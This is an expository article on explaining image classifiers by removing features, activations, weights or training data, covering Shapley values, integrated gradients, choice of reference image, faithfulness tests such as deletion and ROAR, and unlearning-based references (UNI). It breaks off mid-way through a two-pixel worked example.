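# Explaining image models by removal: attribution through unlearning, and the problem of defining a concept

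## What does it mean to explain a prediction by removing something?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "ski resort". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network gives the right category for most pictures in a large labelled collection. The finished network may be accurate, but it comes with no explanation of why a particular picture got a particular score. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply one, and one family of their methods removes something and measures how much the prediction changes.

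What can be removed depends on the network's structure. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image, and each filter, or unit, produces a map with high values wherever its pattern occurs. These outputs, called activations, differ from picture to picture, while the numbers that define the filters, called weights, are fixed after training. Many of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched ordinary objects. Unit 150, for example, responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as runways and hangars.

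Here, a feature is anything the output can depend on, such as a pixel, a region of the image, or a pattern in the activations. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to a prediction.

### Three choices behind a removal score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, introduced the term "removal-based explanations" for methods that score features by taking them away, and identified 26 such methods in the literature. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which says that if two cases are alike except for one circumstance, and the outcomes differ, that circumstance is part of the cause. Although the 26 methods look very different, three choices are enough to specify each of them.

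The first is how to remove a feature. A classifier $f$ expects a complete image $x$ with $d$ features and cannot take an input with some of them missing. A method therefore needs a substitute, $F(x_S)$, that gives a prediction from a subset $S$ of the features. It should agree with $f$ when all the features are present, and it should not depend on the values of the absent ones. Deciding what should replace the absent features is hard. The crudest method sets them to zero, so that $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$. Others use grey, pixels from other images, or the output of an image generator, and a few train a new model that never receives the feature. Blurring is popular but breaks the second condition, because a blurred mountain is still visible as a large smudge.

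The next step is to choose which behaviour to measure. Covert and colleagues write this behaviour as a function $u(S)$, which gives one number for each subset $S$ of features that might remain. Often $u(S)$ is the network's score for a single category. It can also be the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, negated so that higher is better and taken either on one picture or averaged over a dataset. The choice matters most when the network is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf because of the snow. The snow gets a large positive attribution if $u(S)$ is the "wolf" score, but a negative one if it is the negated loss, because the prediction improves without the snow.

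The last choice is how to summarize $u$ in a form a person can read. A method can remove each feature $i$ from the full set of features $D$ and score it by $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, or add each feature to an empty picture and score it by $u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset)$. It can also average a feature's effect over many subsets, or search for a small region that accounts for most of $u(D)$. The table lists the choice for seven of the 26 methods.

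| Method | How it removes | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets a patch to zero | prediction | removes one patch at a time |
| RISE | sets random regions to zero | prediction | averages the predictions in which the feature stayed |
| LIME (for images) | default colour, such as grey | prediction | fits a linear model to many masked copies |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blur | prediction | finds a small region whose removal lowers the score |
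| Minimal image representation | extends neighbouring pixels | prediction | finds a small region that keeps the score high alone |
| KernelSHAP | values from other examples | prediction | Shapley value |
| Feature ablation | trains a new model without the feature | loss over a dataset | removes one feature at a time |

The choices are independent of one another, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Two methods can therefore disagree about a picture without either being faulty, because they may measure different things. The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. On a picture cut into a 7 × 7 grid, removing one patch at a time takes 49 altered pictures. Trying every subset takes $2^{49}$, about 563 trillion, so methods that average over subsets have to sample them.

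### Four places to remove from

Covert and colleagues note that this scheme applies to a hidden layer as well as to the image, and to any function that tolerates missing inputs. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that three research communities, which attribute predictions to input features, training data and internal components respectively, have been using the same few techniques on different objects. If we split the internal components into activations and weights, there are four places where removal can happen.

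The familiar approach is to remove part of the input. Occlusion, for example, slides a grey square over the image and records how the prediction changes at each position.

Ablation is removal in the activations. The researcher switches off or replaces part of the network's internal activity and leaves the weights alone. Bau and colleagues set chosen units to zero and tested how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Without the four most important units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, it scored 64.0%, and without the top 20 it scored 53.5%. Accuracy across all 365 scene categories barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The damage was specific to ski resorts, as one would hope if those units carried the evidence for that category.

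Removing something from the weights changes the network itself. This overlaps with ablation, since zeroing a unit for every picture has exactly the same effect as zeroing all the weights that connect it to later layers. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) treats the two as one problem. It gives each component, from a large block to a single parameter, a score and predicts the effect of ablating a group by adding up the scores. But further training can adjust all the weights at once, which allows changes that switching components on or off cannot produce.

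Finally, one can remove training data. The classic procedure, leave-one-out, deletes an example, retrains the model from scratch, and compares the two models' predictions. This requires a new training run for every example, so much of the research tries to predict the result without retraining. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the effect of random deletions almost perfectly, in both vision and language, and does so for one particular trained model rather than for the average of many.

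What a removal tests depends on whether it changes the image, the network or the training data. Painting over a zebra's stripes tests whether the prediction relied on the stripes in that picture. Silencing the units that respond to stripes tests whether the network used those units to make the prediction. Deleting striped animals from the training set tests whether the network would have learned to recognise zebras without them. A network might well need pictures of striped animals to learn the category and still recognise a particular zebra by its outline.

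### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning combines removal in the last two places. It tries to change a finished network's weights in the way that deleting training data would have. The original motive was privacy. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) recounts that since 2014 European law has given people a right to have their data erased, but erasing a photograph from a database doesn't change a network that has already trained on it.

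The standard definition starts by dividing the training set $D$ (the letter now stands for images, not features) into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. In the notation of Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, a training algorithm $A$ produced the original model, $M_o = A(D)$. The retrained model, $M_r = A(D_r)$, comes from running the same algorithm from scratch without the forget set. An unlearning algorithm $U$ has to produce

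$$M_u = U(M_o, D, D_f)$$

such that $M_u$ and $M_r$ are indistinguishable. Training involves chance, in the starting weights for instance, so the comparison is strictly between two distributions of models. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reserves the word "exact" for a perfect match and "approximate" for closeness under a stated measure of distance, and notes that large models can rarely meet the exact standard. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) spells out what a match would involve: the same behaviour as the retrained model on any input, including inputs that have nothing to do with the forget set.

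If we remove one zebra photograph out of a thousand and retrain, the new network will almost certainly still label that photograph "zebra", because it learned the category from the other 999. Under this definition, a correct unlearning algorithm should therefore leave the label unchanged. More generally, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that this kind of removal takes away only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. The paper proposes calling it "untraining", to distinguish it from removing all knowledge of a subject. To make a classifier forget the zebra category, the forget set has to contain every zebra photograph, as in the class-forgetting set-up of *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026). Removing stripes is harder still, because no label marks the pictures that contain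 them, and someone must first decide what counts as the concept.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ would raise the loss fastest, and takes a step the opposite way. Gradient ascent computes the gradient on the forget set and steps along it:

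$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_f(\theta_t)$$

Here $L_f$ is the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step makes the network worse on the pictures it is supposed to forget, but the rule has no stopping condition. If the network gives the correct category a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The retrained model has a finite loss on these pictures, and ascent can push the loss past that value. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), which applies the same rule to language models, describes gradient ascent as prone to collapse.

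A common fix, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) lists under the name NegGrad+, combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set. This helps to protect the rest of the network, but it can still fail. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) show that for logistic regression, a simple classifier, combining descent and ascent can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start. They attribute this to correlations between the two sets. The pictures to forget have a lot in common with the pictures to keep, so changing how the model treats one set also changes how it treats the other. In a 2023 competition on face images that Liu describes, plain ascent scored about 0.06 on a measure of closeness to retraining, the winning entry scored 0.12, and models that were actually retrained scored 0.19. There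 is a separate dispute about whether better methods remove knowledge or only hide it.

### Stripes, a mane and the Shapley value

Even if removal works perfectly, wherever it happens, the scores still have a problem, which an example with two features can show. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras by stripes and a mane, and let $u$ be 1 when it outputs "zebra" and 0 otherwise. In one version of the classifier either feature is enough, while another version needs both.

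| Features present | $u$ if either suffices | $u$ if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| stripes only | 1 | 0 |
| mane only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If either the stripes or the mane is enough for the prediction, removing only the stripes from the full picture changes nothing, so the stripes score 0. The mane scores 0 for the same reason. Read literally, these scores mean that the classifier uses neither feature, even though it has no others to use. If both features are needed, removing either one destroys the prediction, so each scores 1. Adding one feature to an empty picture reverses the scores, so each feature scores 1 when either is enough and 0 when both are needed.

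The most popular way out comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners, and explanation methods apply it with features in the role of partners. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is once more the set of features. The bracket is the gain from adding feature $i$ to a subset $S$ that lacks it. The fraction is a weight, and it has a simple reading: line up all $d$ features in random order, and it is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is a feature's average gain over all the orders in which one could add the features.

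Two features can be added in only two orders. If either feature is enough, the first one added brings the whole gain of 1 and the second brings nothing, so stripes get 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. If both are needed, the whole gain comes when the second feature is added, so stripes again average 0.5. The mane also averages 0.5 in both cases. The scores now add up to the total change in the prediction, whereas the scores from removing one feature at a time add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. But both classifiers now get the same scores, so the scores no longer distinguish them.

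Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, and two of them determine the scores in this example. Interchangeable features must get equal scores, and the scores must sum to the total. Two interchangeable features with a total of 1 therefore get 0.5 each, whatever happens when only one is present. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a case with three independent features that average zero, where the model computes $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ and all three equal 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1, yet changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ has twice the effect of changing $X_1$.

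One can recover the lost information by scoring pairs as well as single features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, do so with the quantity

$$u(\{i,j\}) - u(\{i\}) - u(\{j\}) + u(\emptyset)$$

which is zero when two features act independently. For stripes and mane it comes to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either suffices, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are needed. A negative value marks redundancy and a positive one marks joint necessity. The price is a longer explanation. A picture with 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, and interactions among three or more patches can matter too.

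### More than one kind of importance

The two zebra classifiers illustrate the philosophical distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions. Kelly and Chockler (2025) define both kinds of explanation for images in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original category when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the category. When either feature suffices, stripes alone are a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary one is stripes and mane together. When the classifier needs both features, stripes alone are a necessary explanation, and the only sufficient one is stripes and mane together.

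Of the methods in the first table, Meaningful Perturbations searches for a necessary region, which the prediction cannot do without, and minimal image representation searches for a sufficient one, which is enough by itself. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that the Shapley value measures sufficiency more than necessity. They prove that $u(S)$, as Shapley-based methods usually define it, is the probability that the features in $S$ suffice for the outcome, so the Shapley value is the average amount by which adding a feature raises that probability.

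Real classifiers can also be redundant, like the zebra detector. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of the images. Their widest search found two or more sufficient regions with no patch in common in 18% of images, and in 31% if the regions could share one patch. (The text of the paper gives an average of roughly two separate regions per image, but its own breakdown works out nearer 1.2.) The true share is probably higher, because a narrower version of the search found only 13%, and failing to find a second region does not prove that none exists. For a sizeable minority of images, then,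 a low score from removing one part at a time may only mean that the network could rely on another part.

Extra evidence can also hurt a real network's prediction, which the zebra example assumed could not happen. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet50 network to classify an image as "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to "eft", a young newt, even though the network classified the whole photograph as "ladybug". Across three networks, their sufficient sets averaged only about 4% of the image, far less than the ten of 49 patches that Shitole and colleagues needed for most pictures. The two figures are not really comparable, because Kelly and Chockler required only that the top category stay the same. In one of their examples, a washbasin, confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04.

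*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common methods do not reliably find either sufficient or necessary features. One precaution is to run the test in both directions, as Bau and colleagues did. They first removed the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts. In a separate test, they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, and accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, to 77.7%. As a group, the 20 units were close to necessary and close to sufficient for that category, though neither test shows how much each unit contributes.

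## What should stand in for a removed part of an image?

An image classifier takes a number for every pixel, or three for a colour picture, and none of the numbers it accepts means "no pixel here". Zero usually means black, a value halfway up the scale means grey, and the network processes either one as part of the picture. Other kinds of input have the same problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. Entering zero describes a patient with a fatal blood sugar level rather than a missing measurement.

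A reference image, which most papers call a baseline, stands for "nothing relevant here". Occlusion replaces one patch of the input at a time with part of the baseline, while other methods start from the whole baseline.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each one. It needs no reference because nothing is removed. But it describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and it can vanish where the score has levelled off.

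A function with a single feature shows this. Let $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature, although the output would fall to 0 if $x$ were 0. This problem is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same function, in a different notation, to argue against plain gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Large networks behave similarly. When Sturmfels and colleagues faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, the score for the correct category rose while the picture was still very dim and then barely changed.

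The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, is to collect the gradients along the whole way from the reference image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The network receives the reference at $\alpha = 0$, the photograph at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average gradient for pixel $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel's value. For $\min(x, 1)$ with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the input at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

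The agreement is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. If the computed scores don't add up to that difference, the sum needs more steps.

The straight path from the reference to the input is also a choice. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole score of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

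They advise choosing a reference that scores near zero, so that the attributions divide up practically the whole output, and that contains no signal of its own. The second condition is necessary because someone could doctor a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and using that picture as the reference would leave traces of it in the explanation of an elephant. For object recognition they recommend a black image. They add that random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges.

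### What each reference image assumes

With a black reference, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero for any black pixel in the photograph, so the pixel's score is zero however much it matters to the network. Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale whose black parts get no credit. Occlusion with black patches fails in the same way, since painting black over black changes nothing. Pixels that are dark but not black get some credit, but Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) point out in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that they need a disproportionately large gradient to get much.

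This result is defensible if black means "absent", because a method shouldn't give credit to something that isn't there. But the person running the method chose that meaning, and in a killer whale black is half of the animal's pattern. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, includes a test for cases where a value of zero carries meaning, such as a heart rate of zero.

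A reference of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. A white reference, for example, gives no credit to white fur. Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives. One gives every pixel the value furthest from its own, which keeps the factor in front of the integral from vanishing. But the result still carries a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy is more natural, as it keeps the general layout and loses the detail. But a pixel in a smooth area barely changes when blurred, so smooth areas get little credit and edges and fine texture get a lot. With random noise, some pixels happen to be close to their replacements and lose their credit by chance, which makes the map speckled.

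Choi and colleagues tested each reference on pictures where its assumption should do the most harm, using ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. On photographs with altered brightness or colour saturation, integrated gradients with a black reference missed dark parts of the object, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot. On blurred photographs, a blurred reference produced smooth maps that picked out nothing meaningful. On noisy photographs, a noisy reference gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. These are example pictures rather than measurements, made under conditions chosen to expose the faults. They confirm that the biases exist, but not how often they spoil the explanation of an ordinary photograph.

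Averaging over many references makes the scores depend less on any one of them. Expected gradients does this with references usually drawn from the training photographs, so a pixel loses all its credit only if it matches every reference. The scores take more computation to stabilize, and someone still has to decide which collection of images represents absence. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) proposes a version that averages over images of pure noise and needs no photographs.

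Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, think that the field has mostly ignored this question. They write that an attribution, like a car's speed, means nothing until one says what it is relative to. An attribution explains the difference between two outputs by the difference between two inputs, and many popular methods leave the second input unspecified. The dependence on a second input follows from completeness, and pointing it out helps correct the habit of reading a map as simply "what mattered".

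Cui and Fan also show that the two parts of the 2017 advice can conflict, because a reference without signal may not have a neutral output. For example, DETR, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, outputs boxes and category scores even for a completely black image. They conclude that the input alone should determine the reference. Any image will do if the scores are read as a comparison with it, but they recommend the all-zero image because, they argue, people and networks both treat pixel values as measured from zero.

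That recommendation is weaker than the rest of the argument. It doesn't help with the killer whale, and the colour that zero represents depends on convention. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* black has the value −1, which would make the all-zero image grey. Cui and Fan also recommend judging explanations by their attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. But completeness holds for every reference image, so a small error shows only that the gradients were added up accurately. A map that ignores half the whale can still have a small attribution error.

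### Checking an attribution by removing what it ranks highest

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on, so attributions can't be checked against a known answer. Judging a map by whether it looks right is risky. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a network that classified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, on images in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. A simple edge detector produced a convincing outline of each digit, but the network relied heavily on the corner. Researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes, whether or not they look convincing. The usual tests of faithfulness remove pixels again, this time to check the attribution scores.

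Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two most common tests in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and plots the probability of the original category against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image without the evidence and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a large area is better.

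Both tests need a reference of their own. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but the choice of reference can change which method scores best.

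*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best possible ranking orders pixels by $w_i x_i$, as integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE do. If the test adds noise $u$ to the pixel instead, the output changes by $w_i u$, and the best ranking depends on the weights alone. Plain gradients then score best, as does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Both groups of methods describe the model correctly, but for different changes to its input, and each scores best when the test makes the change it describes.

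In deep networks, the choice of reference can matter a great deal, but its effect varies so much that a result for one method and network is little guide to another. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for a ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet pictures, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own variant, which replaces the straight path, varied by only 0.03 across the three. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve references and finds no consistent ranking across networks. On the EVA-02 network, five plain-colour references had deletion scores within 0.002 of one another, at about 0.54, while a reference made by shuffling blocks of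 the picture scored a much worse 0.66.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps also score better in the deletion test and spread-out maps in the insertion test. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph and changes it only slightly in the first steps.

A third test checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined the measure that later papers call MuFidelity. One picks many random sets $S$ of pixels, all of the same size, replaces each set with reference values, and computes the correlation between the scores in the set and the drop in the output:

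$$\mu = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; F(x) - F(x_{S \to x'})\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $x_{S \to x'}$ is the photograph with the pixels in $S$ replaced. A value of 1 would mean the scores predict the drops perfectly, up to a change of scale.

Measured correlations are far below 1. Choi and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the pixels at a time and tested seven methods on six networks. Integrated gradients averaged between 0.05 and 0.11, and no method averaged more than 0.18 on any network. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. They also averaged absolute values, so a map with a strong negative correlation would have counted as a success. Perhaps all seven methods are poor, but it is just as possible that replacing a random quarter of the pixels disturbs a network in ways that no sum of scores could predict.

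The tests' individual faults matter more because the tests can also disagree with one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The first measure is how well the scores predict changes in the output, the second is whether the selected features are enough to keep the prediction, and the third is whether removing them destroys it. The zebra classifier needs only stripes or a mane, so "stripes" is a perfect explanation by the second measure but a worthless one by the third. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use of the explanation must justify the choice of measure.

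### Removing and retraining

Deletion has a more basic problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised in 2017. A photograph full of grey holes looks like nothing in the training set, so the score may fall because the holes removed evidence or because the network was not trained on such images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test pictures correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. Training on damaged pictures therefore reduced the loss in accuracy from about 76 percentage points to about 13.

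Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this finding. It applies an attribution method to every picture in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new network should lose. Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 methods on three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each setting. As controls, they included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. The table gives some of the ImageNet results.

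| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after removing 50% | Accuracy after removing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 39.23% | 10.41% |

Integrated gradients, with a black reference, did worse than chance. The two methods that did well compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the picture and combine them by averaging the squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking the variance (VarGrad). Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was no better than a single map. Negative scores account for a small part of the gap. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of a single map, so that strong evidence against the category also ranked high, the basic methods did slightly better than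 chance.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeats the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. Integrated gradients again did badly, as accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing alone improved the result of one of the other maps. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that the successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. When the removed pixels are scattered, a network can infer them from their neighbours. The holes may even help, because a new network can learn to recognise an object from the pattern they make, and random holes have no such pattern. A map may therefore do badly on ROAR because it is speckled, as well as because it is wrong.

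The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR tests a series of new models, so it measures which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to the original model. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with two features that carry nearly the same information. If a model uses only the first, a faithful attribution gives that feature all the credit. A model retrained without it uses the second instead and is almost as accurate, so ROAR counts the faithful attribution as a failure.

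Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant, and testing at several levels of removal should show which, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. The first argument is reasonable for large drops in accuracy like those in the bottom rows of the table, although strictly a drop shows only that the pixels contained usable information. Testing at several levels doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the faithful attribution still scores badly at the level where it was right.

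Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of why retraining is necessary shows how different the two questions can be. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the answer, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it held up until the four informative features started to be removed. They treat the early fall as an artefact. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 irrelevant features to cancel that noise out of the other four. Such a model does depend on the irrelevant features, and the early fall correctly reflects this. The retrained models don't need them because the four informative features can cancel the noise among themselves. Retraining gives the right answer about the data,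 but the test without retraining is better for explaining why the first model made its predictions.

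## How can unlearning an image supply its reference image?

Using a fixed reference assumes that absence looks the same for every network and every photograph. Choi and colleagues, who documented what black, blurred and noisy references miss, propose unlearning-based neural interpretations (UNI), a method in which the network determines the reference. UNI first changes the network's weights slightly, so that the altered copy is less confident about the photograph. It then searches for a picture close to the photograph that makes the original network as unconfident as the altered copy, and uses that picture as the reference for integrated gradients. The idea is that the network was relying on whatever the search has to change in the photograph. Choi and colleagues write that UNI "eliminates all external assumptions except for the model's own predictive bias".

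### From altered weights to an altered image

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $F(x;\theta)$ the list of probabilities it gives to all the categories for an image $x$. $F_c$ is the probability of the category to be explained, and $L$ is the loss on this one image. UNI begins with a single step of gradient ascent:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}$$

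The formula divides the gradient by its length, so the weights always move a total distance of $\eta$, which is 1 by default. Without the division, a photograph that the network classified confidently would hardly change the weights, because its loss and gradient are both close to zero. UNI takes only one step, so it doesn't matter that gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

UNI needs the altered copy only for its output on the photograph, which becomes a target. The next stage leaves the original weights alone and searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the original network produce the same output. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities:

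$$C(\delta) = \sum_k F_k(x;\hat\theta)\,\log\frac{F_k(x;\hat\theta)}{F_k(x+\delta;\theta)}$$

It is zero when the two lists are equal. Each round of the search moves the pixels a little way against the gradient of $C$, then rescales the whole change to a fixed length $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \mu\,\nabla_\delta C, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

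The default is ten rounds, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The length of $\delta$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels.

Choi and colleagues use a toy model to explain why the search matches the whole list of probabilities, not just the probability for the category in question. The model is a sum of three bell-shaped curves fitted to three points, and they unlearn one of the points. Several inputs then give the original model the same total output as the unlearned model. At one of the two nearest inputs, the curves for the other points contribute to the match. Matching each curve's output separately leads the search to the other input, where those curves don't contribute.

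The last stage is ordinary integrated gradients with the original weights, from the reference $x' = x + \delta$ to the photograph:

$$A_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{\partial F_c\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{B}(x-x');\,\theta\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The default number of steps, $B$, is 15. Choi and colleagues bound the error of this sum by $M\|x-x'\|^2/2B$, where $M$ depends on how sharply the network's output curves along the path. The error is small because the reference is so close to the photograph, and in their example pictures a single step gives much the same map as 30. The whole procedure takes one gradient for the weights, ten for the search and 15 for the integration, which is about as much computation as a run of ordinary integrated gradients with few steps.

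### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier's confidence is $F(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Let the weights be (2, 0) and the image (1, 1). Pixel 2 has zero weight, so it doesn't affect the confidence, which is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$.

The gradient of the loss $-\log F$ with respect to the weights is $-(1-F)\,x$, which here is $-0.119$ times (1, 1). One normalised step of ascent therefore subtracts 0.707 from each weight, giving new weights of (1.293, −0.707). The altered classifier's confidence in the image is $\sigma(0.586) = 0.642$. Because the two pixels are equally bright, the step changed both weights equally, even though the original classifier did not use pixel 2.

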